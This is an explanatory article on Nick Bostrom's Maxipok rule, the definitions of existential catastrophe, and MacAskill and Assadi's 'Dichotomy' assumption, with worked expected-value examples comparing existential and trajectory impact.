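# The Maxipok principle and the assumption that long-run outcomes are near-dichotomous

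## Existential catastrophe and the value of the long-run future

Maxipok is the moral rule that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximize the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs. Nick Bostrom proposed it while he was a philosopher at the University of Oxford. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparable, permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Philosophers now discuss the rule mainly in the debate over longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe in *Essays on Longtermism* as, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Some of Maxipok's critics are themselves longtermists, but they deny that avoiding catastrophe is the only good way to improve the long run. Much of the disagreement is about the assumption that nearly every possible future is either close to worthless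 or close to the best attainable.

### Measuring the value of a future

Nobody knows for certain how an action today will affect the distant future, so philosophers in this debate usually compare actions by their expected value. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, define this as the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two programmes. The first saves 100 lives for certain. The second has a 10% chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving nobody. Although the second will most likely achieve nothing, its expected value is 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 200 lives, so by this standard it is twice as good as the first.

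Some people find that ranking wrong. Greaves and MacAskill treat expected value as a convenient starting point and argue that their conclusions hold even under considerable risk aversion. They are less confident about very small probabilities of very large payoffs, where they concede that the result may depend on using expected value.

Gambles can also be used to measure the value of whole futures. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use "eutopia" for a future that achieves most of what was possible. On their definition, eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for sure. The same method can place any future on a scale where near-term extinction is worth 0 and the best attainable future is worth 1. A guaranteed future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good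 as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9, so it is better than any gamble between the best future and extinction with less than a 90% chance of the best.

A fraction of this kind expresses which risks of extinction would be worth taking for something better. It is a poor guide to how pleasant a future would seem to a visitor from the present. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) sets existential catastrophe at 0 and near-best futures at 1, and he places even a society free of today's glaring flaws close to 0. This placement is one of the main points in dispute. The scale also extends below 0, since a future of astronomical suffering would be worse than no future. Some moral views do not allow comparisons this exact, and on those views "30% of the best" has no clear meaning.

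### What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sets apart disasters from which humanity could never recover. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade or a world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover from either. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an unrecoverable disaster, or existential catastrophe, more fully as either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic, permanent loss of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. An existential risk is a threat of such an event.

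The words "Earth-originating intelligent life" are broader than "the human species". If our descendants changed so much that biologists no longer classed them as *Homo sapiens*, Bostrom would not consider that alone a catastrophe, and might consider it a great improvement. The word "premature" excludes a civilization that realized a reasonably large part of its potential and then died out when the universe ran out of usable energy, which Bostrom would count as a success.

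Extinction is only one of the four classes of catastrophe that Bostrom distinguishes. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi give the example of a world that falls permanently under a stable global totalitarian regime. Humanity survives, perhaps for millions of years, but loses most of what it could have achieved.

Extinction is not always the worst possible outcome. MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a permanent dictator who wants to make things as bad as possible. On the scale above, extinction sits at zero and the dictator's world lies far below it. Bostrom allows that an existential catastrophe might be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. But he mentions fates worse than death only in a note and does not explore them, so his calculations measure the loss from a catastrophe by the good future it would prevent.

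### Parfit's comparison

The case for giving such events special weight owes much to a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 and that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everybody. Everyone agrees that peace is the best of these outcomes and that killing everybody is the worst. Parfit asks whether the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He believes most people would say it is, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

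Parfit argues that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. In a population of eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second 80 million more, so his claim is false if only immediate deaths count. His argument rests on the future that survivors could have. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If its whole possible history were a day, the 5,000 years recorded so far would take up about 0.4 seconds. The survivors of the first war could still have the rest of the day, while the second war would leave no survivors.

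Parfit's answer therefore depends on the surviving 1% rebuilding civilization. If they never did, the first war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference between the two wars would disappear. Bostrom thinks that even a completely collapsed civilization would probably rebuild eventually, and that anyone who predicts permanent collapse should explain what would prevent recovery. Parfit's answer also depends on counting the absence of future people as a loss, though nobody would be alive to suffer from it.

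### Bostrom's estimate

Bostrom makes the comparison numerically, explicitly assuming that lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that, for a given quality and length, a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists.

If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, that gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then have an expected value of at least a hundred million lives, which is a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

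Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. When he includes both, his lower bound is 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if this bound has only a 1% chance of being correct, he writes, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs actually give a figure ten billion times higher, which shows how little his conclusion depends on the exact numbers.

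The first estimate is more sensitive to the assumed number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill, drawing on work by Toby Newberry, include a scenario in which humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species. A million years at ten billion lives per century gives 10^14 lives. With that figure, Bostrom's one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in existential risk is worth a million lives. This is still remarkably large for so small a change in probability, but it is a hundredth of the first estimate.

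Greaves and MacAskill reply that a cautious scenario does not settle the expected number of future people, because the largest scenarios dominate any average. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to it. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the expected number depend mostly on the most speculative part of the forecast, so a reader who distrusts tiny probabilities of vast payoffs has good reason to use the smaller figures. Bostrom himself notes that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value in this way.

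The moral assumptions are just as open to challenge. Someone who thinks we have reason to make existing people happy, but not to create happy people, will not accept that 10^16 unlived lives are a loss, though they can still think extinction terrible. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe a kind of loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, whatever the total welfare in it. This view gives a strong reason to prevent extinction, but the reason doesn't scale with the number of future lives, so it cannot show that reducing the risk by one hundred-millionth is better than saving a million people.

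### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that for a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, safety matters more than speed: the probability that humanity eventually settles the universe matters more than how soon it does so. He accepts that the loss from delay is extremely large, since very advanced technology could sustain an enormous population of happy people across the reachable universe, and every year of delay means that lives worth living go unlived.

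If the future would last a billion years at a steady level of value, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. An existential catastrophe would destroy practically all of it, so lowering the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point gains 1% of the total, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent is tiny by comparison. This is why Bostrom says, in a remark MacAskill and Assadi quote, that for utilitarians of this kind minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four."

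The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out that writers often use Bostrom's title for the loss from a future that fails or goes badly wrong, though he originally meant the loss from a future that arrives late.

Bostrom compares two ways of helping the long run, which are reaching a good future sooner and making it more likely that we reach one at all. This comparison leaves open how important a third way is, which is to improve the future we reach.

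### Strong longtermism and trajectory change

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-run future. It goes further than longtermism, which makes the far future one key priority among others. Greaves and MacAskill divide strong longtermism into two claims about the most important decisions. The first is that any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that most of the good such an option does is in the far future. They define the far future as everything after a surprisingly long time, such as a hundred years.

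Greaves and MacAskill test strong longtermism against one of the best short-term uses of money they know, bednets that protect people from malaria. These save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. With 10^14 future lives at stake, $100 spent on preventing extinction would match that if it cut the risk by 2.5 × 10^-16. Strong longtermism needs the far-future benefit to be many times larger than the near-term one, but the required cut in risk is still very small. Their claim is comparative, and they do not deny that bednets do a great deal of good.

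This definition does not mention catastrophe, a point that Beckstead (2013) developed in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He distinguished three benefits of a good deed: its ordinary, fairly immediate benefits, the benefit of speeding up development, and the benefit of a trajectory change, which is a shift in the world's long-run course. Thomas Edison mostly sped up development, because somebody else would have invented the light bulb a little later. The US Constitution is an example of a trajectory change, because its drafters could easily have written a different document and it has since become hard to alter.

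Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. *Past and future trajectory changes*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses the term more narrowly, to mean a lasting change in how good the future is that does not come from changing the probability of existential catastrophe. The narrower usage is more helpful for judging Maxipok because it separates the benefits the rule is designed to capture from those it leaves out.

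Beckstead accepts that the far future matters most but disputes the inference that we should therefore choose actions mainly by their effect on existential risk. The inference assumes that reducing this risk is the most effective way to improve the long run, and he finds no robust argument for that in Bostrom's reasoning. Extinction would be a far bigger loss than slightly worse social norms, but which problem is better to work on also depends on how much effort each already receives and what additional effort would achieve. In a later restatement, Beckstead adds that astronomical waste may come from a lower quality of life as well as from a smaller population.

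Bostrom's own numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose humanity is likely to survive, and a reform would make a future of 10^16 lives one millionth better throughout. The reform would be worth about as much as 10^10 lives, roughly a hundred times more than the tiny reduction in risk that Bostrom used to make his case. To be worth that much, the improvement would have to last a billion years, whereas extinction lasts without anyone's help. But if people alive today can bring about improvements that last, caring about the long run may not mean caring only about existential risk.

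## The Maxipok rule and the meaning of an OK outcome

In 2002 Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", which he defined as "any outcome that avoids existential disaster." He restated it in 2013 in almost the same words, changing "okay" to "OK" and "disaster" to "catastrophe". He also described it more explicitly as a rule for "impersonal" moral action, in which people act out of concern for humankind as a whole. It does not cover personal decisions, such as how parents spend a weekend with their children.

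In both papers, Bostrom calls Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion, which other considerations can outweigh, because people clearly have moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He meant it to help people set priorities. In 2002 he worried that they would spend their altruism on projects that merely feel good, since existential risks do not currently hurt anyone and reducing them brings less emotional reward. In 2013 he added that if safety work does many orders of magnitude more expected good than the alternatives, people who want to benefit humanity should concentrate on it. Critics usually examine a firmer version. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi phrase Maxipok as what one "should" do when pursuing the impartial good, which has led to a dispute over whether a rule of thumb can be false.

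### Maximin, extinction and expected value

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejects maximin here because no action can completely remove the risk of extinction. For example, a collapse of the vacuum state of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever we do, so under maximin we should choose the action with the greatest benefits if extinction is about to happen. Bostrom concludes that maximin implies we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

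Suppose a government can spend its budget on pandemic defenses, which leave a 1% chance of extinction, or on a year of festivals, which leaves a 5% chance. The worst outcome of either choice is extinction, but people would have a better last year with the festivals, so maximin favors the festivals. Maxipok favors the defenses because they give a 99% chance of survival rather than 95%. Bostrom adds that his objection to maximin does not necessarily affect the principle John Rawls made famous under the same name, which concerns making the worst-off group in society as well off as possible.

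In 2002 Bostrom called Maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule". To satisfice is to accept whatever is good enough instead of looking for the best. Under Maxipok, every OK outcome is good enough, and we maximize only the probability of getting one. Outcomes that are not OK also count equally. Most people would think it a great improvement to replace a 2% chance of a permanent world of torture with a 2% chance of extinction, but this would leave the probability of an OK outcome unchanged.

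Maxipok is also different from minimizing the risk of extinction. Bostrom notes that monitoring the world's population to stop anyone misusing a dangerous technology could lead to a permanent repressive regime. If such monitoring cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by two, someone who only wanted to minimize extinction risk would adopt it, while someone following Maxipok would not. In 2002 Bostrom also classed "technological arrest" as an existential disaster, so permanently halting technology for safety would leave humanity no chance of an OK outcome.

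Maxipok can conflict with maximizing expected value, and this conflict matters most for the later debate. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. Suppose that a surviving civilization would otherwise be worth 1 and that no other catastrophe threatens. The expected value is then 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Maximizing expected value therefore requires refusing the world government, as it would for any permanent loss of quality greater than 1%. Maxipok requires forming it, because that raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%.

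Bostrom writes that the right decision reduces to following Maxipok "given certain assumptions". In this example, one sufficient assumption is that surviving futures hardly differ in value.

### Four classes of existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts catastrophes by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity. He defines technological maturity as having close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilization could settle space on a large scale, redesign human biology and build conscious machines.

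Bostrom counts every human extinction before technological maturity as a catastrophe, even one that would be fairly benign under some theories of value.

Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilization might collapse and never recover, or level off far below maturity because a stable world regime blocks new technology. It might also collapse and recover repeatedly. Bostrom doubts this cycle could continue forever, because something would have to destroy civilization every time without ever killing everyone, despite chance and whatever each civilization learned from the last.

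Stagnation would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition even if life remained pleasant. A peaceful civilization that kept roughly today's technology for a billion years could contain the 10^16 lives of his conservative estimate, but that is only one part in 10^36 of the 10^52 lives in his larger estimate. The standard for an "OK" outcome is therefore much higher than the everyday word suggests.

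Flawed realization means that humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The flaw may be there from the start. Machines might replace us and run a rich civilization without being conscious, leaving nobody to enjoy it, or the future might be full of minds much less happy than they could have been. Or a civilization might start well but be bound to decay. Bostrom suggests that humanity could split into factions that can never reunite, or that rival colonizers could burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

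Subsequent ruination occurs when a mature civilization starts with good prospects but later loses them permanently, perhaps to hostile aliens. Bostrom thinks the probability may be low, because a civilization spread over many worlds could survive any local disaster and would have few dangerous technologies left to discover. He also sees little practical reason to worry about subsequent ruination now, because we can affect what happens after maturity only by getting there in good condition.

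Bostrom's 2002 paper used different classes, called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and their boundaries were not quite the same. For instance, a bang had to be a relatively sudden extinction, and a whimper was a gradual loss of the things we value.

### The value judgment in "OK"

In Bostrom's phrase "dismally and irremediably flawed", a flaw is irremediable if nobody can feasibly correct it later, and dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realized. Whether a flaw is irremediable is mostly a factual matter, but whether it is dismal depends on what is valuable. Bostrom acknowledges this by calling existential risk "in part an evaluative notion". He compares it to the concept of democracy. A black hole is clearly not a democracy, but we cannot classify some other things without taking a position on values.

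Some futures are easy to classify. Bostrom expects general agreement that it would be a catastrophe if a small population lived miserably forever in a ruined ecosystem while great technology went unused. Classifying other futures depends on contested moral views. Bostrom suggests that a mature civilization that never helped wild animals could be a flawed realization if helping them is an important value. In 2002 he considered, without endorsing or rejecting, the view that a desirable future must include many of the people alive today. On that view, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilization would be an existential disaster if it took eighty years, unless medicine or cryonics kept today's people from dying first.

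Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about the probability of an OK outcome. Even if everyone agreed about values, they could all be wrong. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Everyone might wish for the same future because it looked best to them, and it could still be dismally flawed.

### The threshold problem

Bostrom does not specify how small a "small part" of humanity's potential is, so even people who agree about values have to decide for themselves. His standard for success, achieving a "reasonably large part" of that potential, is just as vague. For example, a future worth 40% of the best attainable one does not clearly achieve either a small part or a reasonably large one.

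Suppose the threshold for an OK outcome is 10% of the best future's value. Raising the future's value from 9% to 11% turns a catastrophe into an OK outcome, so it counts fully under Maxipok. Raising it from 11% to 99% counts for nothing because 11% was already OK, although the gain is 44 times as large. If one project had a 1% chance of achieving the smaller improvement, it would add a percentage point to the probability of an OK outcome and 0.02% of the best future's value in expectation. A project with a 1% chance of achieving the larger improvement would add 0.88% in expectation without changing the probability of an OK outcome.

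With the same line, Maxipok can also favor some terrible trades. A policy might lower the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9% but reduce the value of every surviving future from 0.99 to 0.11. If catastrophe is worth zero, expected value would fall from about 0.89 to about 0.10. Maxipok would still favor the policy because it makes an OK outcome slightly more likely.

Moving the line to 90% fixes both examples. An OK outcome is then a near-best future, and Maxipok becomes the rule of maximizing the probability of one. But raising the future's value from 89% to 91% of the best would still count, while raising it from 11% to 89% would not. A future worth 85% of the best would be an existential catastrophe, even though the words "drastic" and "dismal" hardly fit it. Moving the line would also change the probability of existential catastrophe. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had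 studied the question typically estimated total existential risk this century at 10–20%. If near-best futures are as hard to reach as MacAskill thinks, the chance of falling short of one is far higher.

Other writers put the line in very different places. *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum summary of the argument in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describes an existential catastrophe as something that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would, which puts the line near zero. The book chapter *Democratising Risk* says that, under an approach it labels techno-utopian, failing to fully realize humanity's potential would be an existential catastrophe. That would put the line close to 100%, much higher than Bostrom's wording suggests.

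### Definitions based on expected value

Some philosophers have tried to define existential catastrophe without the idea of lost potential. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) start with the simplest alternative, defining it as extinction. They imagine an inescapable totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If existential catastrophe means extinction, the catastrophe is the eruption, but most of the loss happened when the regime took control. Bostrom's definition puts the catastrophe at the takeover, which seems right.

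Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the example so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. If the takeover is not a catastrophe because some potential remains, Bostrom's definition leaves out the kind of event we should try to prevent. If it is a catastrophe and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential is not all-or-nothing, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

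For example, suppose the future was worth 0.5 in expectation before the takeover, and that escape would restore that value. If life under the regime is worth nothing and the chance of escape is 1%, the takeover reduces expected value to 0.005, a loss of 99%. If that chance later disappears, humanity loses the remaining 0.005, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count this as a second catastrophe. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises a hundredfold. They call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such a gain existential hope.

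Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a similar definition by asking what "potential" could mean. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, then a 1% chance of escape leaves humanity's potential intact, and the takeover does not count as a catastrophe. If it means the value humanity would achieve by acting as well as it could, the definition excludes many of the most worrying cases, which are worrying because we do not expect humanity to act well. Greaves concludes that potential should be understood as expected value.

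Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe by the value that an event actually destroys. Helping someone across the road would then be an existential catastrophe if it led, through a chain of unforeseeable accidents, to a permanent tyranny a century later. She finds this a little strange, since nobody would have had reason to prevent the good deed, but not clearly wrong.

On the definition Greaves prefers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Write E for expected value before the event, E_C for expected value if the event happens, and E_X for expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The loss is large enough if

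E − E_C > α(E − E_X),

where α is the fraction that counts as large. With extinction at zero, this means that the event leaves less than 1 − α of the earlier expected value. Greaves says α could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable, and she thinks some vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself is vague. By requiring permanence, she excludes a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and the world then returns to normal.

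Greaves calculates E_C from what an event would cause, ignoring what it would merely reveal. In Greaves's example, people living under a dictatorship hope to overthrow it, unaware that AI has made it permanent. If they discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, but the discovery would not cause the loss, because the dictatorship was already permanent.

These definitions measure a loss against what people had reason to expect, whereas a 10% line measures the outcome against the best attainable future. An outcome can therefore pass one test and fail the other. If the future has an expected value of 0.1 and an event fixes it at 0.09, only a tenth of the expected value is lost, so there has been no catastrophe, even though the future is below the 10% line. If the expected value was 0.9 and an event fixes it at 0.4, the loss is 56%, which is a catastrophe when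 α is 50%, even though the future is worth four times what the line requires.

These definitions also make it harder to say what an OK outcome is. If humanity falls under a tyranny, escapes and goes on to a wonderful future, an existential catastrophe has occurred, so strictly the outcome is not OK. But if fifty unexpected setbacks each reduced the remaining expected value by 5%, only about 8% of the original would be left (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). No single setback is large enough to be a catastrophe, so the outcome would be OK unless we counted all fifty as one event.

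Large improvements raise a further difficulty, because under Maxipok they count only if missing them would be a catastrophe. If the future seemed likely to be worth 11% of the best possible future and someone found a way to raise it to 99%, this would be an existential eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think we should seek such events just as we try to avoid catastrophes. They also think missing this improvement would be a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, since he measures losses against the most optimistic future we could reach. Greaves shows that reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope often coincide. When a much better future is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, securing it would greatly raise expected value and losing it would greatly lower it, so making that future more likely both reduces risk and increases hope.

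### When Maxipok becomes true by definition

If existential catastrophe means only extinction, Maxipok is a bold claim that anyone who fears permanent tyranny has reason to reject. If it means any future less than 10% as good as the best possible one, Maxipok is still bold, because it implies that the difference between 11% and 99% is unimportant or beyond our influence. If the threshold is 90%, there is much less to dispute. People who want the best possible future already have reason to make near-best futures more likely, and the main remaining disagreement is about the value of improvements that fall short of a near-best future.

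The expected-value definitions come closest to making the rule trivial. For someone who judges actions by expected value, losing a large fraction of that value is bad by definition. Bostrom avoids this by insisting that the claim "existential catastrophes are bad" is not a conceptual truth. Greaves acknowledges that her definition picks out terrible events only if premature extinction would itself be terrible, and that people who doubt this need a different benchmark. Even for those who accept the benchmark, Maxipok includes one substantive claim, that preventing large losses should take priority over preventing many small ones or achieving gains.

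That claim weakens as α gets smaller. In the world government example, forming the government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, a permanent loss of about 4%. If α were 1%, forming the government would count as an existential catastrophe, and Maxipok would imply refusing it. This removes the counterexample, but only by counting almost any lasting loss as a catastrophe, which reduces Maxipok to little more than advice not to make the future worse.

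A more informative defense of Maxipok keeps the threshold for an OK outcome low and makes a factual claim about which futures are likely. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested that most lasting changes that move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, most of these changes are themselves existential catastrophes, and a world government that reduces the future's value by exactly 5% is an unusual case.

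## Dichotomy and what it would take to justify the rule

Bostrom gave a factual defense of this kind in a 2013 email to Beckstead, who had sent him a draft objecting to the astronomical waste argument. That argument concludes that we should choose actions mainly by their effect on existential risk. Beckstead wanted to replace this conclusion with a broader one. As he later restated it, which action is best depends mainly on how we expect each one to change the world's development trajectory. Preventing a catastrophe also changes the trajectory, so the broader conclusion is harder to deny, but it gives less guidance.

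The objection matters only if smaller changes can last. Future people would presumably fix most of the problems we leave them, but Beckstead answered that they might not want to if their values had also changed, or might find it too difficult. His example was a constitution that inefficiently favors some classes of people and can be amended only by a large supermajority. If that supermajority never forms, the future stays somewhat worse than it could have been, even though the constitution is not an existential catastrophe.

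Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, but that at the extreme it becomes "do what is best," which gives no guidance. He added that getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe. In a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones." If many scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in value, the concept is less useful and we need a more complicated calculation. He thought extinction divides futures sharply, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the optimal track over time.

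Bostrom qualified this defense by allowing that, in some scenarios, the world's values and its ability to coordinate might vary more or less continuously, and the long-term outcome might vary with them. Beckstead agreed that a key question is whether advanced civilizations could settle into many different states or would converge on something close to the best. But he thought we would need high confidence in convergence before the astronomical waste argument alone could show that reducing existential risk matters more than other trajectory changes. He and Bostrom therefore agreed on what the argument requires but disagreed about how likely that requirement is to be met.

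### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi made the disagreement precise. They compare each action with a baseline in which people simply waste the time or money under their control. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, and K the expected value of the future if none does. The subscript x stands for the action and b for the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of the future is P × K, so the action improves on the baseline by

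P_xK_x − P_bK_b.

Adding P_xK_b and subtracting it again leaves the total unchanged but lets us group it into two parts:

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The left part is the action's existential impact, the value of a higher chance of avoiding catastrophe if surviving futures stay as good as they were. The right part is its trajectory impact, the value of making surviving futures better, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

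Suppose a project raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 90% and the expected value of surviving futures from 0.5 to 0.6. Overall expected value rises from 0.40 to 0.54. Of the gain of 0.14, existential impact accounts for 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and trajectory impact for 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This split is slightly arbitrary because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the gain depends on both the higher chance of survival and the higher value of surviving futures. MacAskill and Assadi's formula counts this 0.01 as trajectory impact, but one could equally well count it as existential impact. The overlap is negligible for the small changes that a single project can achieve.

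In their world government example, the government raises the chance of survival from 0.99 to 1, so its existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01. It also lowers the value of surviving futures from 1 to 0.95, so its trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The total is −0.04. If the permanent loss were 1% instead of 5%, the two terms would cancel.

Other dangers do not change this threshold. With an independent 20% chance of some other catastrophe, both terms would shrink by a fifth and the total would be −0.032, but the government would still break even at a loss of 1%. The threshold does depend on how long the danger from bioweapons lasts, and MacAskill and Assadi specify the risk only for this century. If the risk stayed at 1% per century without a world government, the cumulative chance of extinction would reach 4.9% after five centuries and 5.9% after six, so a government that permanently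 removed the risk would be worth a 5% loss. But people would still have a reason to wait if they could form the government later or find a less oppressive defense.

### A precise version of Maxipok

To test Maxipok against this formula, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. They suggest, for example, that "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact and "close to near-best" 88%. The small gap allows trajectory impact to matter a little.

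Suppose a foundation can fund either a vaccine programme with an existential impact of 0.010 and no trajectory impact, or a constitutional reform with an existential impact of 0.002 and a trajectory impact of 0.012. The reform is best overall, with a total impact of 0.014, and the vaccines achieve only 71% of that. But the reform has only 20% of the vaccines' existential impact, far below 88%. If a decision with the highest stakes looked like this, the precise version of Maxipok would be false.

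The precise version is weaker than Bostrom's rule in one respect. It implies that the best actions overall do well at reducing existential risk, but not that the actions that reduce existential risk the most are good overall. If we replace the constitutional reform with a surveillance regime whose existential impact is 0.0101 and whose trajectory impact is −0.05, the vaccines are best overall and have 99% of the regime's existential impact, so the precise version holds. Yet someone who literally maximized the probability of an OK outcome would choose the regime, and the future would be about 4% worse. To justify the literal rule, we need some assurance that actions can do neither much good nor much harm to surviving futures.

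### From Dichotomy to Maxipok

Dichotomy is MacAskill and Assadi's name for the assumption that would provide both assurances. It concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe, so the welfare of aliens we never affect does not count. According to Dichotomy, the distribution of this difference across possible futures is "very strongly bimodal", whatever we do. This means that many futures cluster at a low or near-zero value, many others at a high one, and very few lie between.

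The words "whatever we do" are essential because even if every future that is likely today were worth either 0 or 1, a treaty might be able to fix the future's value at 0.5. Dichotomy therefore also requires that no action can move the future outside the two clusters.

Dichotomy seems hard to believe at first, because the permanent dictator whom MacAskill and Assadi imagine could apparently make society as bad as possible, as good as possible or anything in between. They still take Dichotomy seriously because of three arguments: that surviving societies converge on a near-best form, that value has an upper limit which is easy to approach, and that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others.

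Maxipok does not follow from Dichotomy alone. MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions, which they consider fairly innocuous and do not challenge. One is that we can meaningfully change the total probability of the futures in the low cluster. The other is that moving the future within a cluster makes very little difference compared with moving it from one cluster to the other.

They give the argument in words, but with a few symbols we can see how narrow the clusters have to be. Let the low cluster be at 0 and the high cluster, of width w, run from 1 − w to 1. Every future without a catastrophe lies in the high cluster, so K_x and K_b can differ by at most w. Trajectory impact can therefore add or subtract at most w.

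Let M be the greatest existential impact of any available action. That action might reduce the quality of surviving futures, but by no more than w, so its overall impact is at least M − w. The best overall impact must be at least as large. An action that is near-best overall achieves 90% of the best, which is at least 0.9(M − w). No more than w of this can be trajectory impact, so its existential impact is at least

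0.9(M − w) − w = 0.9M − 1.9w.

This is at least 0.88M, as the precise version requires, whenever w is at most M/95. Under the same bound, someone who follows the literal rule and chooses an action with the greatest existential impact falls short of the best overall impact by at most 2w, or about 2% of M.

### How close to dichotomous is close enough

The derivation compares the width of the high cluster with the reduction in risk that we can achieve, whereas MacAskill and Assadi's assumption compares that width with the distance between the clusters, which is usually far larger. Suppose the best available project raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, so M is about 0.01. The high cluster must then be no wider than about 0.0001. If surviving futures ranged from 0.99 to 1, a reform that was certain to move us from the bottom of that range to the top would be worth as much as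 the one-point gain in survival, even though most people would call that distribution highly dichotomous.

The high cluster doesn't have to be as narrow if reforms might fail, as most might. If an action has a chance q of changing where in the high cluster we end up, its trajectory impact is at most q × w. When q is also one percentage point, a cluster about 1% wide is narrow enough. So Dichotomy supports Maxipok much better if our influence over the quality of the future is as weak as our influence over survival. Someone who thinks we can shape the world's lasting institutions fairly reliably, but can barely affect the risk of extinction, can use Dichotomy to justify Maxipok only if surviving futures are almost exactly equal in value.

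A high cluster that contained all near-best futures, from 0.9 to 1, would be too wide for the 88% test in either case. A guaranteed improvement from 0.91 to 0.99 would be worth 0.08, the same as an eight-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. If the improvement had only a 1% chance of success, it would be worth 0.0008, less than a tenth of the value of a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. An action could then fail the 88% test even though reducing risk was still the main priority. The 90% and 88% figures are only illustrative, and a defender of Maxipok could reasonably accept looser ones.

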